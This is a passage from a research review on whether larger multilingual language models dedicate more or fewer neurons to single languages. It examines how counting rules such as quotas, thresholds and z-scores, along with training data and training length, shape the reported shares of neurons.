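| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,359,872 | 0.15% | 34 | 3 | 36% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 2,129,920 | 0.09% | 23 | 2 | 22% |

The totals include more than feed-forward neurons. LLaMA-2 7B has 42,496 units per layer, which is exactly the sum of the outputs of the four attention weight matrices (4 × 4,096), both halves of the gated neurons (2 × 11,008), and the outputs of the feed-forward block (4,096). By this count, only about half of the units belong to the neurons that LAPE examines.

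Kojima and colleagues report that any two languages share less than 5% of their language-specific neurons. This is true of the smallest XGLM model, which they use as their example, but Spanish and French share 8.4% in BLOOM 560M and 7.0% in BLOOM 1.7B. The low overlap is also partly due to the method. Suppose a neuron is equally active in French and Spanish texts and inactive in the rest. When the method scores this neuron for French, it counts the Spanish texts as errors, so the neuron's average precision is only about 0.5. If at least 1,000 neurons score higher, the method won't select it for either language.

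The overlap between languages falls as models grow, but two random sets of 2,000 neurons would also overlap less in a larger model, because there are more neurons to choose from. Averaged over all 15 pairs of languages, the overlap drops from 46 neurons to 23 and then 12 in XGLM, and from 55 to 40 and then 31 in BLOOM. Relative to chance, it hardly changes in XGLM, at 2.6 times the chance level in the two smaller models and 2.7 times in the largest. In BLOOM, it rises from 3.0 to 5.4 times the chance level. Chance is a rough baseline, because the selected neurons cluster in certain layers, but the fall in the raw overlap clearly can't be taken as evidence that larger models dedicate more neurons to single languages.

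The intervention results are just as hard to interpret. The effect is much weaker in the two LLaMA-2 models, which are the largest, but they were also trained on far less text in languages other than English, and 2,000 neurons is a much smaller share of their total. In XGLM and BLOOM, the effect does not rise or fall steadily with size.

LLaMA-2 responded better to the intervention when the researchers gave it an English sentence to translate and didn't name the target language. On one set of sentences, the intervention raised the average share of outputs in the right language from 1% to 67% in the 7B model and from 6% to 41% in the 13B model. The translations also improved, while XGLM and BLOOM often produced unrelated text in the target language. The intervention was less effective in the 13B model, but this could be because the researchers used 2,000 neurons in both models, which is too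 few for the larger one.

The best support for the view in this study is the location of the neurons. Kojima and colleagues summarised each set's distribution over the layers with two numbers, one for each end of the model, where a number below 1 means that neurons are concentrated at that end. For the top 1,000 neurons, the number for the output end was below 1 in every model and language. The number for the input end was usually below 1 too, and the clearest exceptions recurred across sizes of the same model family. German had no cluster near the input in BLOOM at any of the three sizes (1.74, 2.14 and 2.12), and neither did Spanish in either LLaMA-2 model (1.76 and 1.68).

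Even here, there is some sign that size has an effect. Between BLOOM 560M and BLOOM 3B, the number for the input end rose from 0.56 to 0.83 for French and from 0.52 to 0.95 for Spanish, so the early cluster became weaker. In XGLM, both numbers were lower in the largest model than in the smallest.

### Two sizes of Aya-Expanse

Gurgurov and colleagues published LAPE counts for the two sizes of Aya-Expanse, which allow another comparison within one model family. At a quota of 1%, the counts add up to 8,426 assignments of neurons to languages in the smaller model and 8,600 in the larger one. These sums and the percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

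The average number of languages per neuron, which is the number of assignments divided by the number of selected neurons, barely changed between the three sizes of LLaMA-2. Gurgurov and colleagues don't report how many neurons they selected in either Aya model, so this average can't be calculated for those models. If they selected a full 1% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, that would be about 4,590 neurons, and its 10,074 assignments would average 2.2 languages per neuron.

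It would be risky to assume that a full 1% of neurons was also selected in Aya, because this may not have been true of every model. Mistral-Nemo-12B has only 5,349 assignments, about half as many as the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, although its related languages also share many neurons. If the full 1% was selected in both Aya models, the larger one had more selected neurons but almost the same number of assignments, so each neuron served fewer languages on average. That would support the view that larger models dedicate more neurons to single languages, but the totals are too puzzling to rely on.

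How the assignments divide between languages doesn't depend on the missing number:

| Language | Aya-Expanse-8B | Aya-Expanse-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 1,636 (19.4%) | 1,107 (12.9%) | 1,492 (14.8%) |
| Chinese | 702 (8.3%) | 656 (7.6%) | 681 (6.8%) |
| Japanese | 636 (7.5%) | 676 (7.9%) | 638 (6.3%) |
| Maltese | 433 (5.1%) | 568 (6.6%) | 617 (6.1%) |
| French | 211 (2.5%) | 280 (3.3%) | 269 (2.7%) |
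| German | 211 (2.5%) | 240 (2.8%) | 284 (2.8%) |
| English | 55 (0.7%) | 51 (0.6%) | 61 (0.6%) |

The two Aya models are very similar apart from Tibetan. Across all 21 languages, about 9% of the smaller model's assignments would have to move to a different language to match the larger model's percentages. Matching Llama-3.1-8B would take only about 11%, and Aya-Expanse-32B is slightly closer to Llama-3.1-8B (8%) than to the smaller Aya model. So neither size nor model family makes much difference to this division. The choice of test languages and the way LAPE scores them may explain most of the pattern.

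In another test, the Aya models did resemble each other more than they resembled Llama. Gurgurov and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into the tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. They then identified the language of those tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, uncertainty about the output language rose towards the last layers. In both Aya models, it started high and fell. Aya's developers trained it specifically for multilingual use, so training is a more likely cause of this difference than size. However, the test used only six short questions, and it measures the language of the likely output rather than the share of neurons for each language.

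### Whether the tests could have found an effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that their models covered too small a range of sizes. But Zeng and colleagues found that translations became more similar with size in BLOOM over the same range, so it was wide enough for some effects of size to appear. Either the shares of neurons really stay constant as models grow, or the four classes are too coarse to show a change.

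A modest change would have been easy to miss. In the XNLI test, 3.12% of the neurons in BLOOMZ 7.1B are active in exactly one language. If the share were 2.5% in the smallest model, it would have risen by about a quarter, but this would appear as a difference of only 0.6 percentage points on a chart where most neurons are inactive. Without a margin of error, readers can't tell whether the data rule out a rise of that size.

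Fernandes and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their coefficients, so their claim that capacity shares are constant has some statistical support. The neuron studies include no comparable estimates. To support the claim that size changes little, a study would have to count language-specific neurons using a threshold at several sizes of one model family, repeat the count on different samples of text, and show that the share changed by less than a stated amount.

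## How the way of counting decides the share

Researchers select language-specific neurons by quota or by threshold. With a quota, they select a fixed percentage of a model's neurons, as Tang and colleagues did, or a fixed number, as Kojima and colleagues did. With a threshold, they select every neuron whose score passes a set value. Much of the disagreement about the effect of model size comes from differences between these rules.

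### Quotas and a changing share

Suppose a model with 1,000 neurons has 20 that are each specific to one language, and a model with 10,000 neurons has 50. The true share falls from 2% to 0.5%. The table shows the share each counting rule would give.

| Rule | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 (2%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Quota of 1% | 10 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Quota of 20 neurons | 20 (2%) | 20 (0.2%) |
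| Threshold that only the dedicated neurons pass | 20 (2%) | 50 (0.5%) |

The 1% quota misses half of the dedicated neurons in the small model, and at least half of the neurons it selects in the large model aren't dedicated. Because it always selects 1% of a model's neurons, it gives an unchanged share and ten times as many language-specific neurons in the large model, whatever the true share is. The quota of 20 neurons correctly gives a falling share, but only by luck, since it would give the same fall if the true share had risen.

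A quota can still give an indirect sign of a changing share. If dedicated neurons become rarer, a 1% quota has to include neurons further down the ranking, so the selected set should look less specific. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong effect of this kind for tasks, rather than languages, by selecting the most important neurons for each task in six models and measuring how much the selections overlapped. With a quota of 0.05%, selections for tasks from the same domain overlapped 5.4 times as much as selections for tasks from different domains. With a quota of 5%, the ratio was only 1.4. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains part of the fall, but the study attributes it to less specialised neurons entering the selection. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found a similar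 pattern for languages, with the damage from ablation less confined to the intended language as the selection widened.

By this reasoning, Tang and colleagues' impression that neurons are more specialised in larger models would be weak evidence that the share of dedicated neurons hasn't fallen, since they give no figures for it.

The size of the quota also affects comparisons between languages. Gurgurov and colleagues counted language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with quotas from 1% to 5%. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

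| Language | Quota of 1% | Quota of 5% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 681 | 2,286 | 3.4 times |
| Japanese | 638 | 2,286 | 3.6 times |
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 5,687 | 3.8 times |
| French | 269 | 1,786 | 6.6 times |
| Maltese | 617 | 5,043 | 8.2 times |
| Afrikaans | 455 | 3,803 | 8.4 times |

With a 1% quota, Chinese has about 50% more language-specific neurons than Afrikaans, but with a 5% quota, Afrikaans has about 66% more than Chinese. Many Afrikaans neurons are probably also active in Dutch, which raises their entropy and keeps them out of the strictest selection. If the true share of language-specific neurons changes with model size, a 1% quota could be strict in one model and loose in another, which alone could shift the balance between languages.

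### Thresholds that move with the model

A threshold lets the share vary freely only if researchers use the same value for every model. Tang and colleagues recalculate LAPE's activity threshold for each model, setting it at a percentile so that 5% of the model's activation probabilities exceed it. With seven languages, each neuron has seven probabilities, so the neurons that pass the filter make up between 5% of the model (if each passes in all seven languages) and 35% (if each passes in only one). The filter would keep the share within these limits even without the 1% quota.

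The method that compares whole activation distributions has a similar problem. Its developers set the cutoff at a percentile because the overlaps between languages vary from model to model. A percentile cutoff is a sensible way to select similar numbers of neurons for an ablation test, but it removes much of the variation in overlap that researchers would want to measure in a study of model size.

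Different rules also give different shares within a single model. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selects 1% of all neurons, the variant by Zhang and colleagues selects 0.40% (1,814 neurons), and the distribution method classifies 0.65% as single-language neurons. The differences are larger for neurons assigned to several languages. Zhang and colleagues' rule assigns 467 neurons to French and Spanish together, and the distribution method assigns 129. For Indonesian and Vietnamese, the counts are 268 and 26. Using one rule for a small model and the other for a large one could therefore show a tenfold difference in shared neurons even if the models did not differ.

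### Shares from 0.3% to 42%

The published shares vary even more. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 20 open models with up to 9 billion parameters in six languages. They looked for neurons whose removal noticeably changes a model's output on every text in a language. They counted neurons that met this condition in all six languages as shared, and called the others "exclusive" to the languages in which they met it. They estimate very roughly that the shared neurons make up about 0.3% of the model, and that each language's exclusive neurons make up about the same share.

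At the other extreme, Zeng and colleagues assign 206,764 of BLOOM 7.1B's 491,520 neurons (42%) to the key region of some language. This total is the sum of their nine published regions.

| | Tang and colleagues, LLaMA-2 70B | Chen and colleagues, rough estimate | Zeng and colleagues, BLOOM 7.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share per language | 0.04% to 0.27% | about 0.3% (exclusive) | 1.5% to 9.4% |
| Share for all languages together | 1% | 0.36% to 1.8% (exclusive) | 42% |

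The range for all six languages in Chen and colleagues' study is calculated from their estimate of 0.3% of the model per language. An exclusive neuron can belong to at most five of the six languages, so the six sets together cover between 0.36% and 1.8% of the model.

Most of the gap between 1% and 42% comes from the selection rule, not from the difference in models. Tang and colleagues also applied LAPE to BLOOM 7.1B, where they selected about 4,920 neurons under their quota. Zeng and colleagues selected 42 times as many in the same model. Both studies selected from the same set of feed-forward neurons, though they used somewhat different languages.

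The gap between 0.3% and 1% may come mostly from the denominator. Chen and colleagues count every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in the attention blocks. A gated feed-forward neuron has two columns and a row, so it can be counted three times. In LLaMA-2 7B, each layer has 11,008 feed-forward neurons in the usual sense. Counting each row or column separately gives 33,024 feed-forward units per layer, plus 12,288 in the three attention matrices that they score. Over all 32 layers, 0.3% of these units is about 4,350, more than the roughly 3,520 neurons that LAPE selects as 1% of the same model.

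Some studies give a share of parameters instead. According to *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, the 8,239 neurons selected for Welsh in Mistral-Nemo-12B contain 126.6 million parameters, or 1.03% of the model. Their share of all neurons must be higher, because the parameter total also includes the attention blocks and the vocabulary.

### Why Zeng and colleagues' regions can't overlap

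Adding up the nine regions works only because no neuron belongs to two of them. This follows from the definition of the z-score. Subtracting the mean makes a neuron's nine scores add up to 0, and dividing by the standard deviation makes their squares add up to 9.

The nine scores add up to 0 and their squares add up to 9, so at most one score can be above 2. If two were, their squares would add up to more than 8, and the other seven scores would have to add up to less than −4. The sum of those seven scores' squares is smallest when the scores are equal, so it would be more than 7 × (4/7)², or about 2.29. The squares of all nine scores would then add up to more than 10, which exceeds the required 9.

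The rule's results depend on the number of languages tested. With L languages, the highest possible score is √(L − 1), which is 2 for five languages. With five or fewer languages, no neuron could score above 2, so every key region would be empty. A neuron could belong to two regions only in a test with at least 11 languages.

The rule also selects many neurons by chance. If a neuron's nine contributions were independent draws from the same normal distribution, each would have a 1.66% chance of scoring above 2. Only one of the nine can score that high, so the probabilities add up, and about 15% of all neurons would land in a key region without really preferring any language. With six languages, the figure would be about 5%. Real contributions are unlikely to follow a normal distribution, so 15% is only a rough estimate. The ablation results show that most regions contain neurons that matter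 for the region's own language, but a substantial part of the 42% could still have been selected by chance.

### What counts as shared or exclusive

In Chen and colleagues' terms, a neuron that matters in five of the six languages is exclusive, and it counts as exclusive five times, once for each language. They compare the two kinds with the ratio

shared neuron ratio = number of shared neurons / average number of exclusive neurons per language.

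Suppose a model has 300 neurons that serve all six languages and 600 that serve five, with 100 neurons leaving out each language. Every neuron serves at least five languages, so all of them are shared in the ordinary sense. But each language has 500 "exclusive" neurons, which serve it but not all six languages, so the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons is 300/500, or 0.6. A reader could easily conclude from this ratio that most of the model's language neurons serve a single language.

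The ratio depends on which languages are tested. If the test leaves out Swahili, the 100 neurons that served every language except Swahili count as shared. Each language then has 400 shared neurons and 400 exclusive ones, so the ratio rises from 0.6 to 1 although the model is the same. Adding a language can only shrink the shared set or leave it unchanged. The shared set can never be larger than the smallest language set, so one language that a model handles poorly can keep the ratio low.

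The z-score rule has the opposite bias. It leaves out a neuron that French and Spanish use equally, while Chen and colleagues count that neuron as exclusive to both, and LAPE can count it as specific to both. A model in which related languages share many neurons could therefore have small language-specific regions by one method and large exclusive sets by another.

Researchers disagree about whether neurons that matter in every language count as language-specific. Zhao and colleagues found that these shared neurons made up only 0.02% of all neurons in Mistral 7B. When they zeroed the language-specific neurons, average accuracy on mathematics questions in languages other than English fell by 8.0 points. Leaving the shared neurons active reduced the loss only slightly, to 7.6 points. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the shared neurons were a subset of the language-specific ones and that neurons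 for general reasoning lay elsewhere. Chen and colleagues, who build on their detection method, instead treat the same kind of neurons as candidates for reasoning that doesn't depend on language.

### A fixed cutoff on the effect of removal

Chen and colleagues' rule is in principle a threshold, so the share could change with model size. But it isn't clear that the threshold means the same thing in every model. They define a neuron's effect as the change in the model's final output when they remove the neuron. According to their appendix, they instead measure the change in the output of the neuron's own layer, because this is much faster. The appendix gives neither the threshold's value nor the method for choosing it.

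Using the same threshold for every model might select a smaller share of neurons in wider models. A feed-forward layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. If these contributions are equally large and point in unrelated directions, the norm of the output is the size of one contribution times the square root of the number of neurons. Each layer of LLaMA-2 70B has 2.6 times as many neurons as a layer of LLaMA-2 7B. If the output had the same norm in both models, each contribution would be 38% smaller in the larger one. If the norm grew with the square root of the hidden state's width, each would be 12% smaller. In either case, a fixed threshold would select a smaller share of neurons in the larger model, even if neurons were equally specialized by language in both. The bias would reverse if the norm grew faster than the square root of the number of neurons.

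Text length also affects the count, because the measured effect combines the changes at all tokens and roughly doubles when a text is four times as long. Languages that a tokenizer splits into more pieces may therefore have more neurons above the threshold. Using more texts lowers the count, because a neuron has to exceed the threshold on every one. Zhao and colleagues used 180,000 English texts but only 20,000 each in Chinese, Spanish and Russian, so a neuron had to exceed the threshold on nine times as many texts to count as English as it did to count as Chinese.

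Zhao and colleagues also describe their rule as a threshold and don't state its value. The settings in their published code, *multilingual analysis*, instead set a quota for each layer, the 2,000 top-ranked neurons in the feed-forward block and the top 1,000 in the attention block. In LLaMA-2 7B, 2,000 is 18% of a layer's feed-forward neurons, but in LLaMA-2 70B it is 7%, so the maximum share would fall as models get wider. Zhao is also an author of the later study with Chen. If that study also used a fixed number per layer, its shares would fall with width for the same reason.

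### A comparable measurement

The table shows what can change with model size under each counting rule. "Neuron" means a feed-forward neuron, and each share is a percentage of all units of the type listed.

| Study | Selection rule | Unit | What could change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1% with the lowest entropy | Neuron | Languages per neuron and location, but not the total share |
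| Kojima and colleagues | 2,000 per language | Neurons and other outputs of weight matrices | Location and overlap; the share per language falls automatically |
| Zhao and colleagues | Effect of removal on every text; fixed number per layer in the published code | Row or column of a matrix | Depends on which rule they used |
| Chen and colleagues | Effect of removal above an unstated threshold | Row or column of a matrix | Shared and exclusive shares, but the threshold's meaning may change too |
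| Zeng and colleagues | z-score above 2 | Neuron | Total share, which they report during training but not by size |
| Wang and colleagues | Activation above zero on the last token | Neuron | Shares of all four classes |
| Armstrong and colleagues | More than 60% of activity in one domain | Neuron | Share of selective neurons |
| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* | Overlap below a percentile set for each model | Neuron | Split between single-language and multi-language neurons; the total share only to a limited extent |

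Comparing shares across model sizes would require the same score and the same cutoff in several sizes of one model family. The score shouldn't depend on how large a model's activations are. The overlap between activation distributions doesn't, because it stays the same if all of a neuron's activations double. Its developers found that three other measures that don't depend on scale selected nearly the same neurons, while two that do selected different ones. Researchers could use the overlap value at the percentile cutoff in one model as the cutoff for every size, then count the neurons that fall below it. Studies that use a quota could provide similar information by publishing the score of the last neuron selected in each model.

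The languages and the amount of text would also have to stay the same. Dravid and colleagues varied the amount of text from 1,000 to 100 million tokens when searching for recurring neurons in one pair of models with about 7 billion parameters each. The set of neurons they found became more stable as the amount grew. A study of language-specific neurons would need a similar check at every model size, since a sample large enough for one model might be too small for another.

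Researchers could shuffle the language labels of the texts and repeat the count to estimate how many neurons count as language-specific by chance. They could then report how many neurons serve one language, two languages and so on up to all of them, at several cutoffs, so they would not have to decide whether a neuron that serves five of six languages is shared or exclusive. They could also ablate equal numbers of neurons with similar scores in each model, to check that the damage is concentrated in one language to a similar degree at every model size.

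## Whether size or training causes the change

If models of different sizes were also trained differently, even a perfect count of their language-specific neurons would not show whether size caused the change in share. Developers rarely change size alone. A newer, larger model has usually been trained on more text, often in a different mix of languages, so its neurons may differ from an older model's for reasons unrelated to size.

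Researchers have tried to separate the effects of size and training by comparing similar-sized models from different generations, following single models through their training, and changing the languages in the training data. The results show fairly clearly that languages can come to share more of a model while its size stays the same, but the effect of size alone is much harder to see.

### Generations of models at similar sizes

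Chen and colleagues made the widest comparison, covering 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They ran 1,000 sentences of web text in each of six languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili) through every model and computed its ratio of shared to "exclusive" neurons.

They then compared models of similar size within a family. Alibaba released Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 in February, June and September 2024, and the ratio rose with each generation. In two of the size groups, the newer models are smaller, so growth in size can't explain the rise there. They grouped Qwen1.5-1.8B with its 1.5-billion-parameter successors, and Qwen1.5-4B with Qwen2.5-3B.

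The ratio also rose with multilingual ability, which Chen and colleagues measured with translated exam questions (MMMLU) and translated school mathematics (MGSM). Within the groups, the average correlation between ratio and ability was 0.92. But the groups are very small. The one for Qwen at 7 billion parameters has only three models, and three unrelated pairs of values would have a correlation of at least 0.92 about one time in eight. A high average over several groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could plausibly reflect a common trend over time, because anything that rose with each generation would correlate with ability. And since one poorly handled language can keep the ratio low, an improvement in Swahili alone could raise both the ratio and the ability scores.

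The 20 models include four sizes of Qwen1.5, three of Qwen2 and four of Qwen2.5. These would allow a comparison by size within one generation, but Chen and colleagues discuss only the change between generations.

### How much the shared neurons matter

Chen and colleagues also asked whether shared neurons had become more important. For each language, they zeroed the shared neurons and the exclusive ones separately and computed

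importance = (rise in perplexity / number of shared neurons zeroed) / (rise in perplexity / number of exclusive neurons zeroed).

Their language-agnostic score is log(1 + average importance over the six languages), where importance is the rise in perplexity per shared neuron zeroed divided by the rise per exclusive neuron zeroed. Suppose zeroing 300 shared neurons raises French perplexity by 30, and zeroing 600 exclusive ones raises it by 20. The rises per neuron are 0.1 and 0.033, so the importance for French is 3. If it is 3 in every language, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. If shared and exclusive neurons have the same effect per neuron in every language, the score is log 2, or about 0.69.

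In LLaMA-1 7B and the Qwen1.5 models, the score was around 1, and Chen and colleagues describe the shared and exclusive neurons as similarly important. In Qwen2.5, zeroing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than zeroing the exclusive ones. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons of recent models have come to support processing that doesn't depend on language, such as reasoning.

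The contrast between generations is large, but the score exaggerates it because perplexity grows exponentially with a model's loss. If a text has a perplexity of 10, raising the loss by 2 adds about 64 to the perplexity, while raising it by 6 adds about 4,000. Tripling the increase in loss therefore makes the increase in perplexity about 63 times as large.

The comparison is also biased towards shared neurons, because neurons with large effects pass the threshold in all six languages more easily than neurons whose effects are near it. Some neurons with large effects may only keep the model's activity in its normal range, which any text requires. Removing such neurons would ruin the output in every language even if they had nothing to do with reasoning.

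Chen and colleagues do report one pattern that follows size. The language-agnostic score is low for Llama-3.2-1B, medium for Llama-3.2-3B and high for Llama-3.1-8B. But Meta made the two smaller models by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then training them partly on the predictions of larger Llama 3.1 models. The models therefore differ in how Meta made them as well as in size, and the pruning itself might have removed or weakened shared neurons.

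They used the same three models to test whether the score could guide further training. They trained only the shared neurons, only the exclusive neurons or an equal number of random ones on 100,000 general documents per language. If a high score means that the shared neurons would gain little from more training, training the exclusive neurons should work better in the 8B model.

In Llama-3.1-8B, training the exclusive neurons raised accuracy on the mathematics questions by 4.0 points on average over five languages, and on the exam questions by 1.7 points. Training the shared neurons raised the exam score by 0.1 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, training the shared neurons raised mathematics accuracy more, by 5.7 points compared with 3.6 for the exclusive neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, the gains were 3.1 points for shared neurons and 4.2 for exclusive ones.

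These gains fit the predictions, but the differences between them are small. The mathematics test has 250 questions per language, so the gap of 2.1 points in the 3B model is about 26 answers out of 1,250. Training random neurons in the same model raised its German score by 6.0 points, which suggests how much a single result can vary. The experiment is stronger evidence that training language-related neurons helps than that the score identifies which ones to train.

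### Concept neurons during training

Following one model through its training holds size constant. Zeng and colleagues found that the regions specific to each language shrank in BLOOM 7.1B during training. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) used a different measure on BLOOM 560M and BLOOM 7.1B in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*. They also trained their own 257-million-parameter model, on equal amounts of text in each of 16 languages, so that they could save it far more often than BigScience had saved BLOOM.

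They first trained a classifier for each layer to identify the language from the hidden state at a single random token. After 1,000 training steps, BLOOM 560M carried clear information about language in every layer. By step 400,000, the classifier's accuracy in the first layer had fallen to 57%, and it dipped again in the middle layers before recovering towards the output. Martins and Dunn found no such dip in Llama 3.2 1B, but they averaged the hidden state over whole sentences and gave their classifier thousands of examples per language instead of 80. Both choices make a weak signal easier to detect.

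In their main experiment, Riemenschneider and Frank took 200 concepts, each a word meaning such as "earthquake" or "joy", and collected English sentences with and without each one. A translation model then translated these sentences into the other languages. For each concept and language, they scored every feed-forward neuron by how well its activity identified the sentences containing the concept, measured by average precision, and kept the top 500.

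Late in training, two languages shared on average about a sixth of their 500 neurons, or roughly 83. Two random sets of 500 from the roughly 100,000 feed-forward neurons in BLOOM 560M would share only two or three. The overlap had been much lower early in training, and most of the increase came before step 100,000. Later checkpoints were almost indistinguishable. The shared neurons were concentrated in layers 10 to 17 of the model's 24, and BLOOM 7.1B showed the same trends.

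In a steering experiment, Riemenschneider and Frank set the top 500 neurons for a concept, selected from Spanish text, to their typical values while BLOOM 560M generated text freely. At step 10,000, the output was mostly in Spanish, and the published examples were about the concept. At step 400,000, the same procedure produced mostly English. The neurons seem to have stayed linked to the concept but lost their link to Spanish. This counts against the possibility that overlap was low early on only because the model barely represented the concepts, which would have made the top 500 partly random.

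They measured the language of these texts systematically but illustrated the content with only a few examples, some loosely related to the concept. The result also didn't hold for every language. Neurons selected from Swahili text never led the model to write a notable amount of Swahili, even early in training, so this test showed no language-specific stage for Swahili.

Concept neurons are also different from language-specific neurons, so BLOOM could develop neurons for earthquakes that its languages share while keeping all its neurons for Spanish verb endings. These results show that training increases the sharing of meaning between languages, but they don't measure how many neurons still serve only one language.

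Riemenschneider and Frank explain the change by limited capacity. At first, a model may have separate neurons for "house", "casa" and "Haus", but as it learns more, it runs out of capacity and has to merge them. If this is right, a larger model trained on the same text should have less need to merge neurons, so size by itself would reduce sharing. That conflicts with the view that larger models rely more on a shared representation. Riemenschneider and Frank find the same trend in both BLOOM models, but they don't test whether the smaller model ends up with more overlap than the larger one, as their explanation would predict.

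### Grammar features during training

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied how BLOOM 1.1B learns to make verbs agree with their subjects. They used crosscoders, which are trained to extract one common set of features from several versions of a model. The main crosscoder had 16,384 features and covered the middle layer of BLOOM after 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens of training.

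To find the features that matter for agreement, they used pairs such as "The farmer is" and "The farmer are". A feature's effect is the amount by which zeroing it would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb, which they estimated from gradients. They then divided the absolute effect at each checkpoint by the total over the three:

relative effect at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / Σ |effect at each checkpoint|.

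A feature with relative effects of 1, 0 and 0 at three checkpoints matters only at the first, while a feature with a relative effect of one third at each matters equally at all three.

Early features often served one language. A feature for the main verb in English sentences had a relative effect of 0.78 at 6 billion tokens, and 0.14 and 0.07 at the other two checkpoints. A feature for relative pronouns in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish had a relative effect of about a third at each checkpoint. Some of the merging across languages had happened before 6 billion tokens. In a separate comparison, a feature for "who" and "that" in the same five languages had no effect after 550 million tokens but a clear one after 6 billion.

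Bayazit and colleagues describe a general shift from features for one language to features for several, but their lists contain exceptions. A feature for plural nouns in all six languages tested, including Arabic and Hindi, had relative effects of 0.83, 0.14 and 0.03 as training progressed, so the model relied on it early and then largely stopped. A feature for the English word "that" still had a quarter of its total effect at the end of training.

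For each language, Bayazit and colleagues took the ten features with the largest effects on number agreement and counted how many each pair of languages shared. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens, but by 341 billion it was well above its level at 6 billion. The model's accuracy on agreement barely changed after 55 billion tokens, even though its languages came to share more features.

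Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those that Hindi did share responded to punctuation or brackets. Bayazit and colleagues attribute this to more complex agreement systems. In Hindi, the verb can agree with the object as well as the subject. Their results come from one layer, so Hindi and Arabic could share more features with the other languages in BLOOM's other layers.

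Experiments with English text suggest how longer training could lead a model to share features across languages. In Pythia 1B, some of the features that mattered after 1 billion training tokens responded to particular word endings, such as "-ists" in "elitists". After 4 billion tokens, the model had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people. A feature for groups of people could be useful in any language, unlike one for "-ists", which is of little use in French or Hindi.

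The two studies differ on timing. Riemenschneider and Frank found little change in BLOOM 560M after step 100,000 of 400,000, whereas Bayazit and colleagues found a large increase over the last five sixths of training in BLOOM 1.1B. This may be because concepts merge earlier than grammar. Together with Zeng and colleagues' results, these studies are quite good evidence that training has an effect, although nearly all of the evidence comes from a single model family trained on a single corpus.

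### Changing the share of English

Training can vary in content as well as length. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* trained four models of 178 million parameters on text that was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. All four models had 12 layers and were trained on 3.55 billion tokens, and the tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language. Any consistent difference between the models should therefore come from the language mix.

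The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each learned feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. They scored each feature by the entropy of its activity across languages, much as LAPE scores neurons. In all four models, features in the middle layers were the most multilingual, and those in the early and late layers were more language-specific. This pattern hardly depended on the amount of English in the training data.

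The mix of languages in the training data seemed to affect how many features the languages shared. At 20% English, about 77% of the features specific to another language were also among the English-specific ones. At 90% English, about 84% were. At 20% English, the four other languages overlapped more with one another than with English, by about 12 percentage points. This gap almost disappeared at 90% English. The researchers conclude that more English in the training data increases the other languages' overlap with English.

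These percentages don't fit the stated definition. A feature counts as specific to a language if it is active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences in which it is active are in that language. A feature can meet the second condition for two languages only if those sequences are split exactly evenly between them, so the overlap should be close to zero, not 77%. Perhaps the researchers used a different rule, such as counting a feature for every language in which it is active often enough, but then many of the "language-specific" features would be general ones. It's also odd that Chinese and Arabic have a higher overlap (86.6%) than French and German (78.1%) in the model with 90% English. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the rise from 77% to 84% is weak evidence for an effect of the language mix.

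The researchers also asked the same models for the opposite of "men" in Arabic. In the model trained on 90% English, a group of features for men and women was active for most of the other languages but missing for Arabic. The group was present for Arabic in the models trained on 50% English or less. When the researchers artificially activated it in the 90% model, that model gave the right answer. In this example, the models were the same size, and the amount of Arabic in the training data determined whether they could use features for Arabic that other languages already shared.

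The researchers also found that a dominant language has fewer features that are active on a large fraction of its tokens. LAPE similarly identifies few English-specific neurons in LLaMA-2. If the dominance of English causes both results, two models of equal size could have different numbers of language-specific units purely because of their training data.

The study also compares model sizes but, as is common in such comparisons, the models differed in training too. A second set of models had 68.5 million parameters and only four layers, and their features were about equally multilingual in every layer. The researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum size to develop middle layers shared across languages. Both sets had 3,072 neurons per layer, so they differed in design mainly in depth. But the smaller models were also trained on simple stories instead of web text, and on 1.37 billion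 tokens instead of 3.55 billion. Four layers may also be too few for separate early, middle and late stages, whatever the number of parameters.

### Separating size from learning

Comparing models within one family avoids some of these problems. All sizes of BLOOM were trained on the same corpus, as were all sizes of LLaMA-2, so the language mix can't explain why Zeng and colleagues found that translations produced more similar activity in the larger models. That result is still the best evidence that size itself has an effect.

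Even when models are trained on the same amount of text, size and learning are hard to separate, because a larger model usually learns more from the same text. After 50 billion tokens, it may predict text as well as a smaller model does after 300 billion. If languages share more neurons as a model learns, the larger model will show more sharing at the same number of tokens because it has learned more, but its size will appear to be the cause.

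Comparing models at equal loss as well as at equal numbers of tokens would help to distinguish the explanations:

| Explanation | Equal tokens | Equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Size itself increases sharing | Larger model shares more | Larger model shares more |
| Larger models only learn faster | Larger model shares more | No difference |
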